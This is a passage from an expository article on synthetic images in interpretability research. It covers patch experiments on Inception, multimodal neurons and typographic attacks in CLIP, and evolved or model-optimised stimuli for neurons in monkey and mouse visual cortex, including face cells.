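(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

The score is the dot product of h and v multiplied by the nth power of their cosine similarity. An image therefore scores poorly if it produces strong activity in a direction far from v's. Because v comes from photographs, the search favours combinations of activations close to those in ordinary use. But an average can blend several kinds of activity, so it needn't match any one photograph.

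The group then compared the images that favoured one class with those that favoured a similar class. One image that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" looked like the red stitching on a baseball. The group suspected that the same detector responds to this stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. To test this, they pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. A small baseball changed the network's top label to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball".

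An example with invented logits shows how the size of the baseball could have this effect:

| Image | Grey whale | Great white shark | Baseball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whale alone | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| With a small baseball | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| With a large baseball | 10 | 13 | 14 |

The baseball always adds more to its own class than to "great white shark", but "great white shark" starts closer to the top.

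Carter and colleagues found two similar cases. An image that resembled a steam locomotive favoured "scuba diver" over "snorkel", apparently because the network uses the same detector for locomotives and air tanks. Noodles favoured "wok" over "frying pan", and they suspect this is because the training photographs show more noodles in woks than in frying pans.

The group tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the label to the intended class in about two in five photographs. This rose to about one in two when the group chose the best size and the best of the four corners for each photograph. The group also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that the patches didn't work merely by covering part of the original object.

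Whales and baseballs rarely appear together in photographs, but combining them exposed a connection that the network probably uses on ordinary sharks. The changed label shows that something in the baseball raises the shark score relative to the whale score, but not that the same detector matters for real sharks. The map supports the link to real sharks because its averages come from ordinary photographs, but covering the mouths in shark photographs and measuring the fall in the shark score would test it more directly.

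The group points out that its manual patches change a label much less reliably than adversarial patches, which a computer optimises for that purpose. The manual patches are interesting because people used the synthetic images to predict which ordinary objects would change the label.

### Pictures and written words in CLIP

A single neuron can also respond to different kinds of input. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues describe a neuron in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image network that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". By comparison, a face detector in Inception V1 responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

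To separate these different kinds of input, the group developed faceted feature visualisation, which steers the search towards a theme such as faces, text or buildings. It first trains a simple classifier to distinguish images of the theme from ordinary images by their activations in an earlier layer. The search then maximises

f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g(x) is the activity in the earlier layer, f calculates the neuron's activation from it, w holds the classifier's weights, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The gradient ∇f reduces the influence of theme features that have little effect on the neuron. Even so, asking for a picture with text tends to produce letters. The group also showed the network images of thousands of English words and recorded which ones excited each neuron most, which is better evidence that neurons respond to words.

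The group used these responses to text to design what it calls typographic attacks. For example, one neuron responds to both piggy banks and a row of dollar signs, so adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog might make the network classify it as a piggy bank. The group wrote the chosen text eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs and counted how often a classifier built on CLIP's activations ranked the target class first, excluding photographs it had assigned to that class before the text was added.

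| Target class | Added text | How the group found it | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | "trash" | Inspecting neurons | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | "shark" | Trying class names | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | "meow" | Inspecting neurons | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | Dollar signs | Inspecting neurons | 7.0% | 36.4% |

These results confirm that written words strongly affect CLIP's classifications, but they are weaker evidence for the value of synthetic images. Of the nine attacks the group names, it found three by inspecting neurons and six by trying short class names one after another. Inspecting neurons did lead to words that search would have missed because they are not class names, such as "meow". According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, handwritten text in an ordinary photograph can often fool the network too.

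The group also tested what CLIP uses some of the neurons for. For each of several emotion words, they gave CLIP a blank image and raised the activation of the image neuron that seemed to contribute most to the word's score. The score rose, as expected. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports that in a different system, which attaches image input to a language model trained only on text, changing such neurons can remove a concept from the image captions.

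Some of CLIP's polysemantic neurons respond to things that share only part of a name, such as Philadelphia, the Philippines and people called Philip. Goh and colleagues suggest that these neurons' responses may start with the shared spelling and then extend to related pictures, although they can't rule out coincidence. If they are right, a neuron's meanings can be related even when its picture shows no common theme.

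### Scenes built from a neuron's other meanings

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, used polysemantic neurons to predict which ordinary objects would mislead a vision transformer version of CLIP. They did this without activation maximisation, by calculating how each neuron affects the output through later layers' attention heads, which pass information between patches of the image. Each neuron's effect is roughly a single direction in the space CLIP uses for both images and text, so they could describe it as a weighted sum of words. One neuron's words included both "yacht" and "cabriolet".

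To make the network mistake one class for another, they scored every word j by

score(j) = Σₙ γⱼₙ (v · rₙ)

Here rₙ is the direction of neuron n, v is the direction from the correct class to the wrong one, and γⱼₙ is the weight of word j in the neuron's description. A word scores highly if it belongs to neurons that push the output towards the wrong class. A language model then wrote descriptions of scenes that combined high-scoring words with the correct object, and an image generator drew the scenes. The researchers removed images that lacked the correct object or contained the wrong one.

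The table shows how many images out of 100 the network misclassified, averaged over three runs. For comparison, the researchers also chose words from random neurons, and words whose representations were closest to v.

| Object shown and wrong class | Random neurons | Closest words | Selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse as automobile | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog as deer | 0.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird as frog | 0.3 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
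| Ship as truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship as automobile | 1.3 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

Most images failed to fool the network, but the selected neurons did best on every task. Their advantage was clearest for dogs and deer. It was uncertain for birds and frogs, because the standard deviation between runs was 4.5 for the selected neurons and 2.9 for the closest words. The language model and the image generator made mistakes, so the low success rates don't necessarily mean the descriptions of the neurons were wrong.

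Like the whale with the baseball, these scenes reveal connections between concepts by combining things that seldom occur together. They are evidence that the mixture of concepts in a neuron can affect the output, but not that an optimised image would have revealed the mixture.

Gandelsman and colleagues also replaced the effects of a whole layer's neurons in CLIP with their averages, and accuracy fell. Accuracy hardly changed when they kept each neuron's strongest effects, which occurred on fewer than 2% of images, and replaced only the rest. In ResNet-50, by contrast, Oikarinen and Weng attributed only about a tenth of a channel's total effect to the top 2% of photographs, though their method probably understates that share. A neuron's rare strong effects therefore seem to matter a great deal, at least in CLIP, which makes it more reasonable to study what excites the neuron strongly.

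More recent work has found similar neurons without optimised images. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes one neuron that responds to aeroplanes and airports in both pictures and text, and another that responds to doughnuts and carrots. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* uses dataset examples because synthetic ones often differ too much from the training data. The diagonal composition that Szokalski and Modrzejewski noticed in 2026, however, did depend on synthetic images.

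### Successes without a count of failures

These cases show that a synthetic image can lead to a true discovery about ordinary computation, but not how often it does. The researchers chose to report them because they worked or were interesting. Carter and colleagues say that many features of their maps may have no effect when pasted into a photograph, and that not every pair of classes yields a patch. They don't say how many pairs they tried. If researchers examine 1,000 images and publish five successes, the success rate could be anything from 0.5% upwards.

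In some known cases, the first impression was also wrong or incomplete. The fur detector in mixed4a, for example, first looked like a detector of dogs' heads. One of CLIP's neurons responds most strongly to African flags and country names, but its moderate responses, which are much more common, seem to be mostly to people's ethnicity. Goh and colleagues discovered this by labelling more than 400 images from across the neuron's range of activation. Someone who saw only the inputs that activate it most would miss a possible source of bias.

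Other artificial images can mislead in the same way. In tests with curves at different angles, unit 406 of mixed4a seemed to detect upward-facing curves but, confusingly, also responded at two other angles. Using photographs, Cammarata and colleagues found that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so it is better described as a detector of tilted circles.

Nobody seems to have counted how often synthetic images suggest something false. The closest figure comes from Goh and colleagues, who examined 50 neurons from one layer of CLIP. They judged 76% interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic but had interpretable facets, and the group couldn't interpret the remaining 6%. However, the group had photographs and words as well as synthetic images, so these figures don't show how often the synthetic images alone would have led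 to the right answer. The figures also leave out networks on which the method fails. The group had trouble making feature visualisation work on the largest CLIP models and didn't know why.

The prediction experiments come closer, because some of them used randomly chosen channels, but they don't measure whether people interpreted a channel correctly.

To measure how often synthetic images lead to false claims, researchers could choose units at random and have people write a specific claim about each one after seeing only its synthetic images. Other people, who had not seen those images, could then test the claims on photographs from the unit's whole range of activation. If they confirmed 40 claims out of 50, the success rate would be 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Researchers would need to count vague claims, such as "responds to texture", separately because they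 are hard to refute. A second group could write claims about the same units after seeing the photographs that activate them most. Comparing the two groups would show whether synthetic images lead to more true discoveries or just to different mistakes.

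## Synthetic stimuli for neurons in animal brains

Neuroscientists can also find images that make a brain cell fire strongly, but they don't know in advance what the cell does when the animal looks at ordinary scenes. In some experiments, a computer uses a model of the cell to search for an image that should make the cell fire strongly, and the researchers then show that image to the animal to check the prediction. Most work on artificial networks doesn't include a check like this.

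### Simple patterns and natural scenes

Hubel and Wiesel found their edge-detecting cells with simple patterns, and most later researchers used such patterns too. Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, argued that to understand how the brain processes what animals actually see, researchers also need to measure how cells respond to natural scenes. In the same journal, Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, agreed that a theory of vision must eventually predict responses to natural scenes, but thought photographs and films were poor tools for building such a theory.

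As with top-activating photographs, a neuron's strong response to a natural scene doesn't show which part of the scene mattered. With a pattern of parallel stripes, a researcher can change the orientation and keep everything else the same. But researchers choose such patterns by guessing what the neuron might detect, so they may never try the pattern that excites it most.

In *Do we know what the early visual system does?*, Carandini, Demb and colleagues (2005) asked how accurately models of neurons predict responses to both simple patterns and natural scenes. Dan and Rust were both co-authors, so the two sides seem to have disagreed more about how to build models than about how to judge them.

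Optimised images have features of both hand-designed stimuli and photographs. They are artificial, but a search finds them, so nobody has to guess what the cell detects. They are also as detailed as photographs, so it can be just as hard to tell which part excites the cell.

### Breeding images from a cell's firing

Gradient ascent requires a network's weights, which nobody can read from a living brain. So Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network Reveals Coding*, used artificial evolution, which needs only the cell's response to each image. They recorded from the inferotemporal cortex of macaque monkeys, a late stage of visual processing where many cells respond to faces, bodies or places.

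Trying images at random would be hopeless, since even a patch of 100 by 100 black or white pixels allows about 10³⁰¹⁰ pictures. The group searched only among images that a generator can produce, using the type of generator that Nguyen's group had applied to artificial networks. They searched for the best codes as follows:

1. Start with 40 codes that produce random grey textures.
2. Show each picture to the monkey for a tenth of a second, and count the cell's electrical pulses, or spikes, shortly afterwards.
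3. Keep the ten codes that excited the cell most.
4. Create 30 new codes by combining pairs of existing ones and changing some of the numbers at random. The more a code excited the cell, the more likely it is to become a parent.
5. Repeat for up to 250 generations, which takes one to three hours.

The group first tried this on CaffeNet without using its weights. Most of the evolved images excited their units more than any of 1.4 million photographs. Xiao and Kreiman (2020) later evaluated the method more thoroughly in *XDream*, again on artificial units because the same tests would take far too long on living cells.

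In the monkeys, the group ran 46 experiments on single cells or small clusters of cells. The response to the evolving images rose significantly in 45 of them. The average rise was between 25 and 84 spikes per second, depending on the animal, while the response to a fixed set of comparison images hardly changed. The strongest responses to evolved and comparison images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the evolved images produced the stronger response in 24 of these. However, the comparison sets were small, some with 108 images and others with 2,550, so a better photograph may well exist for many of the cells.

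Images evolved for one cell on three different days looked similar. Each showed a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown region that contained several dark spots. Among 2,550 natural images, the cell responded most to the faces and torsos of monkeys. Images evolved for another site looked somewhat like a person in a mask and gown, and the photographs that excited it most showed a staff member who visited the animals every day in similar clothing. These photographs excited the site slightly more than the evolved images did.

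The generator also added features of its own to the pictures. Some contained a patch of the same shape, just right of centre, which also appeared when the group evolved images for artificial units. The patch was easy to dismiss because it was always in the same place, but other contributions from the generator could be harder to spot. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity and gaze behavior* gives some reassurance by explaining that this generator can also draw patterns that resemble no object.

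As a further check, the group evolved images for cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of visual processing. Researchers can measure these cells' preferred orientations separately with striped patterns. The orientations in the evolved images matched those measurements fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.59.

### From evolved images to photographs

If an evolved image shows something about ordinary vision, it should help predict how the cell responds to photographs. To test this in three monkeys, Ponce's group ran the evolved images and a large collection of photographs through AlexNet and compared the network's activations in a late layer. They then showed each monkey the ten photographs most similar to the evolved image, ten of intermediate similarity and the ten least similar. The cells fired more in response to photographs that were more similar to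 the evolved image. The median drop from one set of photographs to the next was between 5.7 and 21.1 spikes per second, depending on the monkey.

The cells' responses to evolved images and photographs are therefore related, but this is an easy test. For one cell, the photographs nearest to the evolved image showed cats, dogs and monkeys, and the farthest showed places and objects with straight edges. Someone who knew only that the cell responds to animals could have made the same prediction. A more informative test would check whether the evolved image predicts the cell's responses better than the photograph that activated it most.

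Ponce and colleagues also showed cells three natural and three evolved images at various positions, sizes and angles, and checked whether each cell still ranked the images in the same order. The order was more stable for the natural images, and the group took this as a sign that cells tolerate such changes less when the image suits them better. But they had chosen natural images that were close to, moderately far from and very far from an evolved image, so the responses to them should have differed clearly. The three evolved images all came from the final generation and probably excited the cell about equally, so random variation could easily have changed their order.

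### Optimising on a model, testing on the animal

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, used gradient ascent after all, by building a model of the cells first. They worked with V1 in mice:

1. Show a mouse 5,000 different photographs, plus another 100 that repeat ten times each, and record the activity of more than 2,000 cells through a microscope.
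2. Train a convolutional network to predict each cell's response, allowing for the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running.
3. Start from noise and search for the image that most excites the model of one cell. At each step, average the gradient over four separately trained networks.
4. Over the following days, show the image to the same mouse and record from the same cell.

The experiment produced images for 750 cells, 150 in each of five mice. According to textbooks, V1 cells respond best to a small patch of blurred stripes called a Gabor. Many of the optimised images instead contained sharp corners, checkerboards or curved strokes. The table compares the real cells' responses to these images with their responses to four alternatives. The linear filter is the image that should excite a cell most according to a model without nonlinear steps.

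| Alternative | Cells tested | Optimised image stronger | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear filter | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best patch of a photograph | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Whole photograph around that patch | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The group used the model to choose the best patch for each cell from 5,000 new photographs, then matched the patch's size, position and contrast to those of the optimised image. If the two kinds of image excited every cell equally, chance would produce about four significant results in each direction among 150 cells. Far more cells than that, 52, responded significantly more to the optimised image. But the 11 that responded significantly more to the photograph also exceed four, so some of them probably do prefer it.

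The model predicts that only 1.6% of the photograph patches would excite a typical cell more than half as much as its optimised image does. Only 0.04%, or two patches out of 5,000, would reach three quarters of the optimised image's level. But the patches predicted to excite the cells most closely resembled the optimised images, which is good evidence that the shapes in those images also occur in ordinary scenes and excite the cells when they do.

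Walker and colleagues chose the 150 cells per mouse by first selecting those with reliable, predictable responses, and then favouring those for which the network most outperformed the linear model. These cells are the most likely to respond to something more complicated than stripes, so the experiment doesn't show how common such responses are in V1.

In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) took a similar approach in V4, a middle stage of the monkey's visual pathway. Their images made chosen recording sites fire beyond naturally occurring levels. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, which reuses the recordings, describes the "natural" comparison images as 640 grey images of computer-drawn objects on random backgrounds, so they were not ordinary photographs. The recordings came from three monkeys,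 and the model of each site used the internal activity of AlexNet.

Bashivan and colleagues also controlled several sites independently, even when the sites responded to overlapping parts of the image. This is a harder test than raising one site's activity, because an image with more contrast might excite them all. Each image optimised for a mouse neuron also tended to excite that neuron more than the others.

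### A test on a separate system

With an artificial unit, the search and the measurement use the same network, so a successful search guarantees a high activation even if the image exploits a quirk of that network. Walker's group searched on a model and then measured the responses of neurons in a mouse. An image that exploited a quirk of the model would not have activated the real neuron, but the model's predictions for the optimised images correlated with the measured responses at 0.68 on average.

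The check resembles testing whether an adversarial image fools a second network, but here the second system is the one the researchers want to understand. It also helps show whether the checkerboards are artifacts of the model, because a pattern that came only from the model's strided layers should not increase a living cell's response. But the researchers measure the response to the whole image, so the cell could be responding to the rest of the image and not to the checkerboard. Showing the image again without the checkerboard would reveal whether the pattern contributes.

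The test also cannot rule out interference in the brain itself. If a cell's response mixes several features, a good model will learn the mixture, and the search may produce an image that combines those features in a way that never occurs in nature. The cell would fire strongly, as predicted, but the image would still be a poor guide to what the cell does in ordinary vision.

Evolving images avoids errors in a model of the cell, because each image is scored by the cell's actual response. Ponce and colleagues report that their evolved images excited cells more than images optimised on convolutional models of those cells. But the responses are noisy and recording lasts only a few hours, whereas optimisation on a model can run overnight.

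In *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that the more accurately a computational model predicts a neural system's responses, the less it helps scientists understand that system. An optimised image partly makes up for this because people can look at it, but it shows only what produces the strongest response in the model.

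### Face cells and images without faces

Some cells in the inferotemporal cortex fire much more for faces than for other objects. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, asked whether these "face cells" respond to faces as a category or to visual properties that faces happen to have. They measured each cell's preference by

FSI = (r_face − r_other) / (r_face + r_other)

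where r_face is the cell's average firing for faces and r_other its average for other objects, both measured above the background rate. A cell that fires three times as much for faces as for other objects scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The group counted cells above 0.5 as face cells and those below 0 as non-face cells.

The same evolutionary method produced 39 images from face cells and 47 from non-face cells. The images from face cells excited those cells about as strongly as real faces did. One cell fired at 64 spikes per second above background for its evolved images, compared with 26 for human faces and 18 for monkey faces.

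The group then showed the images to people online. The table gives the results of two of the six tests. In one, people said whether an image contained a face, and in the other they rated how face-like it was from 1 to 5.

| Images | "Yes, there is a face" | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Photographs of faces redrawn by the generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Evolved for face cells | 19% | 1.6 |
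| Evolved for non-face cells | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 |

As a control, the redrawn photographs show that the generator can draw a recognisable face, so its limitations don't explain why people saw so few faces in the evolved images.

The other tests gave similar results. When people described the images for face cells in one word, "monkey" was the most common answer, at 14%, and only 4% wrote "face". When they chose from five categories that included "face", they picked it 44% of the time, against 27% for the images for non-face cells. When asked to click on the mouth, people agreed less on its location than they did for real or redrawn faces. The images for face cells are therefore somewhat face-like, but few people would call them faces.

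The cells were in monkeys' brains but humans rated the images, so monkeys might see faces where people don't. However, people gave photographs of monkeys' faces ratings of at least 3, so they would probably have noticed an ordinary monkey's face in an evolved image.

### Visual properties, or a stimulus outside normal use

Bardon and colleagues conclude that face cells encode visual properties rather than the category "face". A cell that represented the category should respond only to faces, but these cells also respond to evolved images that aren't faces. Experiments without evolved images also support this conclusion. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* reports that when researchers exchanged parts such as eyes and mouths between images, a single part determined most of the response in most cells, and combinations of parts added very little.

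The other reading is that the evolved image takes the cell outside its normal use. Ponce's group suggested that such images may fall outside what the animal would normally encounter. For natural images, the face cells' firing correlated with people's ratings of how face-like each image was, at 0.44 on average, compared with −0.07 for non-face cells. But the evolved images excited the face cells far more than the images' low ratings would predict.

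The same cell can respond to visual properties and still signal faces. Suppose a cell adds up the strengths of four properties, such as a round outline and dark spots. A real face contains all four at a strength of 0.6 each, so the response is 2.4. An evolved image with only two of the properties, at a strength of 1.5 each, gives 3.0, although nobody sees a face in it. But if only faces contain all four properties in ordinary scenes, the cell's firing is still a reliable sign of a face in those scenes, and detecting faces may still be its function.

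Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone, in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, report that category-selective cells are also sensitive to the relationships between objects that an animal usually sees together. For example, a face cell may respond where a body implies there should be a face. Neither a list of local properties nor a strict face category would predict this.

### Least exciting images and alternative peaks

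More recent studies examine more than the single image that most excites a neuron. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* covers cells in macaque V1 and V4 that respond in a graded way to most images. Using a model of each cell, the researchers made the images predicted to excite it most and least, and ranked more than a million natural images by predicted response.

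The choice of cells matters because the least exciting image means little for a cell that is silent for nearly every image. A cell that usually fires at a moderate rate can convey information by firing less as well as more, which is the "bidirectional coding" of the title. The most and least exciting images together still don't determine the responses in between, as the theorem on maxima shows, so the ranked natural images are a useful addition.

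Other researchers look for different images that excite the same cell. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* does this in mice, again by optimising images on a model and testing them on the animal. It also applies the method to a dataset that maps the connections between cells, and finds that cells that receive signals tolerated more variation in the image than the cells that sent them. This is a step towards relating what excites a cell to its place in the circuit.

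Many neurons respond strongly to images with no obvious common subject. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy* gives the example of a monkey neuron that might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. The researchers evolved images for each neuron with two generators at once, which helps to distinguish what the neuron responds to from the biases of either generator. They suggest that such neurons may detect smaller features that recur across objects, which people tend to overlook when they see the whole object.

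### How the rest of the brain uses a cell

A neuron's strong firing doesn't show how other cells use its signal. In an artificial network, a researcher can follow the weights from a unit to the output, but most of a neuron's connections in a brain are unknown. Bardon's group points out that a population of cells might represent faces as a category even if each cell responds only to visual properties. An image that maximally activates one cell could then produce a pattern across the population that the brain doesn't treat as a face.

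Neuroscientists have traditionally held that some cells in the human amygdala and hippocampus, deeper structures involved in emotion and memory, respond to a particular person however that person looks. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala* that it is still largely unknown how the brain gets from the signals of the visual cortex to such a response.

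Bardon and colleagues say that to find out what face cells are for, researchers would have to change the cells' activity and observe the effect. They could, for example, silence the cells while a monkey tries to tell faces from other objects. The images made by Bashivan's group are a gentler way to change a cell's activity, but an image also affects every other cell that responds to it, so those cells could have caused any change in the monkey's behaviour.
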